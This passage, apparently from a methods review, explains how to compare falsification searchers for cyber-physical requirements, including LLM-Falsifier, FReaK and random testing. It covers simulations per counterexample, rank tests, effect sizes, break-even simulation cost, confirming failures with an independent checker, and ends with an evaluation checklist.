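By the same calculation, the language model did worse than random testing on NN, the levitating magnet. It succeeded once, after 97 simulations, and failed in nine runs of 100 simulations each. That is 997 simulations per counterexample, compared with 38.6 for random testing.

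These figures are very uncertain because each comes from only ten runs. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 81%, which puts LLM-Falsifier's expected number of simulations on CC4 between about 82 and 490. Its lead over FReaK could easily be luck. On NN, one success in ten is compatible with a rate of up to 45%, but even that rate would mean about 220 simulations, so random testing is clearly better there. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives a 95% confidence interval with every falsification rate, and other studies could easily do the same.

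Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) point out in *COCO* that the measure also depends on when a method stops a run. Restarting discards everything a searcher has learned, but it can also free one that is stuck. The figure of 159 therefore applies only to LLM-Falsifier with a restart after every 100 simulations, and a different cap could raise or lower it.

Hansen and colleagues simulate restarts to show how much single campaigns vary. They draw recorded runs at random until they draw a successful one, add up the simulations those runs used, and repeat the procedure hundreds or thousands of times. For LLM-Falsifier on CC4, half of these simulated campaigns would succeed at the first attempt. One in eight would start with at least three failed runs and use more than 300 simulations in total.

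If no run succeeds, the data give only a lower bound on the expected number of simulations needed to find a failure. If ten out of ten runs are unsuccessful, the success rate is below 26% with 95% confidence. With a cap of 100 simulations per run, the expected number is then above about 286, a bound that is of little use for rare failures. LLM-Falsifier never violated AT54 in 1,000 simulations, but random testing needs about 4,400 for each violation, so this result doesn't show that the language model is worse.

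### Repeated runs, rank tests and effect sizes

Arcuri and Briand give an example in which random testing finds its first failure after 24, 2 and 274 tests in three runs. The mean is 100, which is far from all three. They also reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used randomised algorithms. About half relied on a single run, only six had 30 runs or more, and none reported a standardised effect size.

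The Mann–Whitney U test, a rank test also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, suits such uneven data. It sorts the runs of both methods into one list, from fewest simulations to most, and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two methods at least this much. One very long run can't dominate the result the way it can in a t-test, which compares means and assumes normally distributed data.

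Failed runs go at the end of the list as ties, but this works only if both methods have the same cap on simulations. If the caps differ, the tester should apply the lower one to both. On CC4, FReaK succeeded in all ten runs and LLM-Falsifier in five, but LLM-Falsifier had a cap of 100 simulations and FReaK had a higher one. FReaK's median was 148 simulations, so at most five of its runs can have finished within 100. The gap in successes therefore comes from the caps.

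Many studies use the Vargha–Delaney effect size to measure how large a difference is, because the p-value of a rank test doesn't measure this. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means that the first method wins every pairing. SimFusion's 33 wins in 36 pairings against the surrogate-assisted search in the braking scenario give 0.92, while its 20 wins on the motorway give 0.56.

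With three runs per method, a two-sided rank test cannot reach the usual 5% level. The six ranks can be divided between the two methods in 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the p-value is 0.1. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect size of 0.9 needs about nine runs per method, compared with about 33 for an effect size of 0.7 and about 130 for 0.6. The competition's ten runs can therefore establish only large differences.

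A method can win most pairings and still need more simulations on average. Suppose method A takes 10 simulations in 70% of runs and 1,000 in the rest, while method B always takes 100. A wins 70% of the pairings but averages 307 simulations. A team that runs many campaigns should choose B, unless it can stop A early and restart it. A comparison should therefore report the expected number of simulations alongside the effect size.

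Arcuri and Briand argue against treating the 5% significance level as a strict limit. An engineer has to pick some method, and if two require the same resources, it makes sense to pick the one that did better, even with a p-value of 0.06. A published claim needs more caution, particularly if it covers many requirements. With 21 separate tests at the 5% level, we should expect about one to look significant by chance even if the two methods are equally good.

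### The break-even simulation cost

A method that needs fewer simulations can still take longer if it is slow to choose them. Suppose a new method needs n₁ simulations and takes t₁ seconds to choose each one, and an old method needs n₂ simulations and t₂ seconds. If n₁ is smaller than n₂, the new method is faster when a simulation takes more than

(n₁t₁ − n₂t₂) / (n₂ − n₁) seconds.

This break-even cost is the extra searcher time divided by the number of simulations saved.

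On AT6b, LLM-Falsifier with gpt-5-mini needed 4.7 simulations and took 81.8 seconds per round, or about 384 seconds in total. Random testing needed 251.3 simulations and almost no time to choose them. LLM-Falsifier needed 246.6 fewer simulations, so it is faster if each simulation takes more than about 1.6 seconds. FReaK needed 6.2 simulations, only 1.5 more than LLM-Falsifier. If FReaK's own computing time is ignored, LLM-Falsifier is faster than FReaK only when each simulation takes more than about 256 seconds.

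The 81.8 seconds per round includes a simulation, so it slightly overstates how long gpt-5-mini took to choose a test. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't report the simulation time separately, but it must be below 4.4 seconds, the average for a whole round with the fastest language model. Choosing a test therefore took between 77.4 and 81.8 seconds. At 77.4 seconds, the break-even times fall to 1.5 seconds against random testing and 243 seconds against FReaK. The round times are averages over all the requirements on the transmission car, so the figure for AT6b alone may differ.

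FReaK also takes time to fit its surrogate and solve for the worst input. If this takes more than about 62 seconds per simulation, the language model is faster however long each simulation takes. If the difference of 1.5 simulations is due to chance, there may be no break-even point.

The next table shows what the total time per counterexample would be on slower simulators if each searcher still needed the same number of simulations. It uses the uncorrected times per round.

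| Searcher | Simulations on AT6b | Total at 1 s per simulation | Total at 30 s | Total at 320 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 251.3 | 4.2 min | 2.1 h | 22 h |
| FReaK, without its own computing time | 6.2 | 6 s | 3.1 min | 33 min |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4.4 s per round | 15.5 | 1.4 min | 8.9 min | 84 min |
| gpt-5-nano, 10.9 s per round | 9.3 | 1.8 min | 6.3 min | 51 min |
| gpt-5-mini, 81.8 s per round | 4.7 | 6.5 min | 8.8 min | 31 min |

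When each simulation takes 30 seconds, gpt-5-nano is the fastest of the three language models, although it needs twice as many simulations as gpt-5-mini. It is slower than gpt-5-mini only when each simulation takes more than about 62 seconds.

Extra machines favour random testing. With 20 machines, it finds a violation of AT6b after about 13 batches on average, and the test length at which the language model breaks even rises from 1.6 to about 46 seconds. The same calculation works for money if fees replace searcher time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues put the fees for their evaluation at roughly $100. Their main experiments alone ran about 6,300 simulations, so the fee per test was probably a cent or two.

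### Choosing what to measure

Hansen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison. One fixes a target and counts the simulations needed to reach it, and the other fixes a budget and compares the results. They prefer a fixed target because a result such as "seven times faster" has a clear meaning. With a fixed budget, one method may reach a robustness of 10 and another 20. Neither has found a failure, and there is no general way to tell how much harder it is to reach 10 than 20.

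The time to the first failure and the number of failures within a budget can favour different methods. Suppose method A finds a failure in every tenth test from the start, while method B trains for 100 tests without finding any and then finds one in every second test. A finds its first failure much sooner and has found more failures at any budget below 125 tests. By 1,500 tests, B has found 700 failures and A only 150. Plotting failures against tests shows where the curves cross, which a single total can't show.

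Ranking searchers by the variety of failures they find can give yet another order, as the braking results of Sorokin and colleagues show. Evenness in the table is their entropy score, which is high when a method's failures are spread equally over clusters.

| Measure | SimFusion | Surrogate-assisted | High-fidelity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per search | 247 | 164 | 76 |
| Clusters reached | 94% | 11% | 60% |
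| Evenness | 43% | 91% | 80% |

SimFusion is first on two measures and last on the third. The surrogate-assisted search has the best evenness although it missed nearly nine-tenths of the clusters, so its evenness score must cover only the clusters it reached. Evenness is therefore useless as a measure of variety unless it is reported with the share of clusters reached.

Cluster counts also depend on how similar two failures must be to be grouped together. *Dynasto* sets its duplicate threshold using scenarios already known to be similar or different, and tunes its clustering on data with known groups. Teams should fix these settings before they see which method they favor.

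The number of failures found per hour reflects both the searcher's computing time and the length of each test, so it is a suitable measure for a team with a fixed set of machines, provided all methods run on the same hardware.

| Purpose | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a controller needs repair | expected simulations to the first failure |
| Collect many examples of failure | confirmed failures within the budget |
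| Find separate defects | clusters of confirmed failures |
| Get the most from a fixed set of machines | confirmed failures per hour |

### Confirming the failures

Setup errors like those behind some of ARIsTEO's early results can make a searcher report failures that aren't real. The competition's independent checker tests whether each submitted input stays within the allowed range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

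The largest discrepancy in the 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues is for AFC27, which limits the fuel controller's error after sudden throttle changes. Part-X reported counterexamples in all ten runs, but the checker confirmed none of them. Part-X also estimated that 59% to 73% of the input space violates AFC27. If that were true, random testing would find a violation within two simulations on average, but it found none in ten runs. Part-X itself took 34 simulations on average to report a first failure, which is also inconsistent with such a high share. An error in the set-up seems more likely than a weak controller.

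Sometimes the checker rejects a valid counterexample. AFC27 requires the throttle to stay below 61.2, and the checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's tests for reaching exactly 61.2. The real values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up. Khandait and colleagues (2025) report that the checker also rejected several counterexamples on the levitating magnet that manual inspection found to be correct. The checker's developer had left the competition, and the organisers had no time to find the bug. An unconfirmed failure therefore calls for investigation, and teams should save their inputs at full precision so that others can repeat the test.

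Even a confirmed violation may be an unavoidable crash, like many of those in the Teach-to-Crash study. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that many methods create situations that no controller could handle, then attribute the failure to the vehicle. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car cannot avoid a collision. A comparison can exclude such tests by applying the same rule, based on the vehicle's braking and steering limits, to every method.

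### Checklist

1. Choose the main measure before running anything, according to the purpose of the tests.
2. Give all methods the same inputs, failure detector, simulation cap and tuning effort.
3. Include random tests and constant extreme-value tests.
4. Count every simulation used for training, tuning and set-up.
5. Run each method at least ten times, or about 30 times if the difference may be moderate.
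6. Divide all simulations, including those of failed runs, by the number of successes.
7. Report a rank test, the Vargha–Delaney effect size and a confidence interval for the success rate.
8. Calculate the break-even simulation cost and compare it with the simulator in use.
9. Rerun reported failures in an independent checker, and exclude those that no controller could have avoided.
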